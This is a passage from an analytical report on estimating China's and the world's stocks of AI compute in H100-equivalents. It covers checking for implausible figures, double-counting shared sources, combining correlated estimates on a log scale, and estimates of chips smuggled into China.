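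The world total could be too low if China makes more chips than analysts think. Chips from Chinese factories don't pass through TSMC or show up in Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI says that chip designers don't disclose exact sales for most types of chip and that Nvidia has been the most informative. Among Chinese designers, its dataset at first covered only Huawei, and it has since added Cambricon. Any production it misses raises both China's stock and the world's. In the invented world, this has a large effect:

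| Uncounted Chinese production | World total | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 8–17% |
| 1 million | 21 million | 12–21% |
| 2 million | 22 million | 16–25% |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Since Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, Huawei's output would be roughly 2.4% of the total. If Huawei actually produced three times that much, China's share of new compute would rise from 10% to about 14%.

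Getting to CAICT's 33% at the end of 2025 would take much more. Even if China owned all 3.6 million H100-equivalents that the seven American companies didn't, it would have needed another 3.1 million in uncounted domestic chips. That is about 30% of everything Nvidia had sold and very hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output.

Comparing estimates with supply totals is also a quick way to catch impossible figures. TRG Datacenters' figure for the United States, 39.7 million H100-equivalents, is more than twice the world's stock at the end of 2025. A similar ranking by Voronoi (2025) lists more than 23 million H100-equivalents and around 188,000 chips for the United Arab Emirates. Each chip would have to be as fast as 122 H100s, while the Nvidia chips at Abilene are each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The data probably included a projected performance for planned campuses but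 no number of chips.

### Counting the same evidence only once

Several sources put the American share at 75%. Pilz and colleagues published that figure for March 2025, and Epoch AI for May 2025. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) gives 75% for the United States and 15% for China, cites Epoch and the Federal Reserve, and labels the data as estimates for 2025–26. The Federal Reserve's chart also used Epoch's clusters. 何 reports that Epoch had put the American share of frontier compute at about 75% at the end of 2025, which may be the same estimate with a later date. The Visuals for Humans chart, the TRG Datacenters rankings and probably the Voronoi rankings are based on the same list of clusters, processed in other ways.

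Together, these repeated figures provide about as much evidence as the original list, which covered 10% to 20% of the world's AI clusters. An average of them would look like agreement among many analysts, even though nobody after Pilz and colleagues added much evidence. Each repetition also tends to make the figure look more recent than it is.

Some dependence between estimates is harder to see because their methods differ. Epoch's data on chip owners are based on its data on chip sales, and Europe 2031 takes its Chinese share from the owner data. When Epoch doesn't know which chips are in a data center, it infers them from what the owner had recently bought. An error in Nvidia's average selling price would therefore shift the world total, the owners' holdings and some data center estimates together. The American and Chinese literatures also overlap, since CAICT gets its server shipment data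 partly from IDC, and Pilz and colleagues used IDC's estimate of Chinese capacity to check their own coverage.

A practical way to test any two estimates is to look for a single mistake that would make both wrong. Many mistakes could do this to two copies of the cluster list. Far fewer could affect both customs records and an official survey of Chinese data centers, so their rough agreement on 7% to 10% is more informative than another chart showing 75% and 15%.

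### Combining estimates as ranges

Estimates can be combined only after they measure the same thing. Averaging 10% and 33% is meaningless when one is a share of chips added since 2022 and the other is a share of servers in place in 2023. The analyst has to choose a date, a unit and a rule for assigning compute to countries, convert each estimate to match, and express it as a range instead of a single number.

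Errors in compute estimates usually work as multiples. An estimate of 2 million that could be off by a factor of two has a range of 1 million to 4 million, not 0 to 4 million. Analysts therefore average such estimates on a logarithmic scale. With two equally reliable estimates, this means multiplying them and taking the square root. If s is the uncertainty of each estimate on that scale, the uncertainty of their average is

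s × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

where ρ measures how far the errors go together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose that one method puts a country's stock at 2 million H100-equivalents and another puts it at 3 million, each with a 90% chance of being within a factor of two. The combined estimate is √(2 × 3), or about 2.4 million. How much the range narrows depends on ρ:

| Shared error (ρ) | Combined range |
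|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5–4.0 million |
| 0.5 | 1.3–4.5 million |
| 1 | 1.2–4.9 million |

In the bottom row, the second estimate adds no certainty, and treating it as independent would wrongly narrow the range by about a third. Nobody can measure ρ exactly for methods like these, so trying both a high and a low value is safer.

A national total has several uncertain parts, such as legal imports, domestic chips and smuggled chips. If the errors in these parts are unrelated, they are unlikely to all go in the same direction, so adding up all the low ends and then all the high ends gives too wide a range. To avoid this, estimators usually have a computer draw a random value for each part from its range, calculate the share, and repeat this thousands of times. They use the middle 90% of the results as the range for the share.

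An analyst can use the same model to find which assumption deserves more research by changing one assumption at a time. In the invented example, where the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, China's share is 11% if it holds 10% of the unlocated chips.

| Assumption | Values tried | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| China's fraction of unlocated chips | 5% to 20% | 8% to 17% |
| Uncounted Chinese production | 0 to 2 million | 11% to 19% |
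| Compute located in China | 0.8 to 1.2 million | 10% to 12% |
| World total, before uncounted production | 16 to 24 million | 11% throughout |

The world total has little effect on China's share in this example, because a larger total adds unlocated chips to China and everyone else in nearly the same proportion. More research on Nvidia's sales would therefore leave China's share about as uncertain as before. Better evidence about Chinese factories or about where the unlocated chips went would reduce the uncertainty far more.

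### A published example: smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimates one part of China's stock, the computing power that smugglers brought into the country through 2025. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then be sold in China, which gives two ways to estimate the same quantity.

The diversion estimate uses a database of smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025. Epoch reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increases it for cases that reporters and investigators missed. The resale estimate is based on the market inside China, including the number of vendors and brokers and how much they sell. The two approaches produce substantially overlapping distributions of possible values. Some sources describe both the diversion and the resale of the same chips, so the approaches aren't fully independent.

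The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 2.3 times the low end, and the high end is about 2.4 times the median, so the uncertainty suits a logarithmic scale.

Epoch's median is roughly a third of its estimate of China's total compute, which must therefore be about 2 million H100-equivalents. Keeping the other two-thirds fixed and changing only the smuggled chips gives

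| Smuggled chips | China's total | Share of 17.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.6 million | 9% |
| 660,000 | 2.0 million | 12% |
| 1.6 million | 2.9 million | 17% |

The world total already includes smuggled chips because somebody first bought them legally, so adding them to China's count leaves the denominator unchanged. Smuggling alone can nearly double China's share. It may also explain much of the difference between the 5% that Europe 2031 takes from Epoch's owner data and the 10% from customs records. The owner data exclude smuggled chips by default, and adding 660,000 of them would raise China's share by nearly 4 points. Customs records can include some, since a chip that leaves one country under a false label may still appear in China's import statistics.

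That appears to have happened with Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone alleging smuggling. But adding those chips to Epoch's median of 660,000 would count them twice, because the median covers all smuggling routes and already allows for undetected cases. The Malaysian figure should instead be used to check whether that allowance was large enough.

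A newer claim implies a higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that is IT power, it would run about 1 million H100s at 1.47 kilowatts each, or about 735,000 chips as new as those at Abilene, worth 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Both numbers would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for cooling.

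The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Epoch's stops at the end of 2025 and Nanos and colleagues published theirs in December 2026. Smugglers could have brought in many more chips between those dates. The world's stock also grew, so a larger number of smuggled chips need not mean a larger Chinese share. At 3.3-fold growth, the world total was around 50 million by early December 2026, and 1.9 million is less than 4% of that. Dividing 1.9 million by the 2025 total instead would give 11%.
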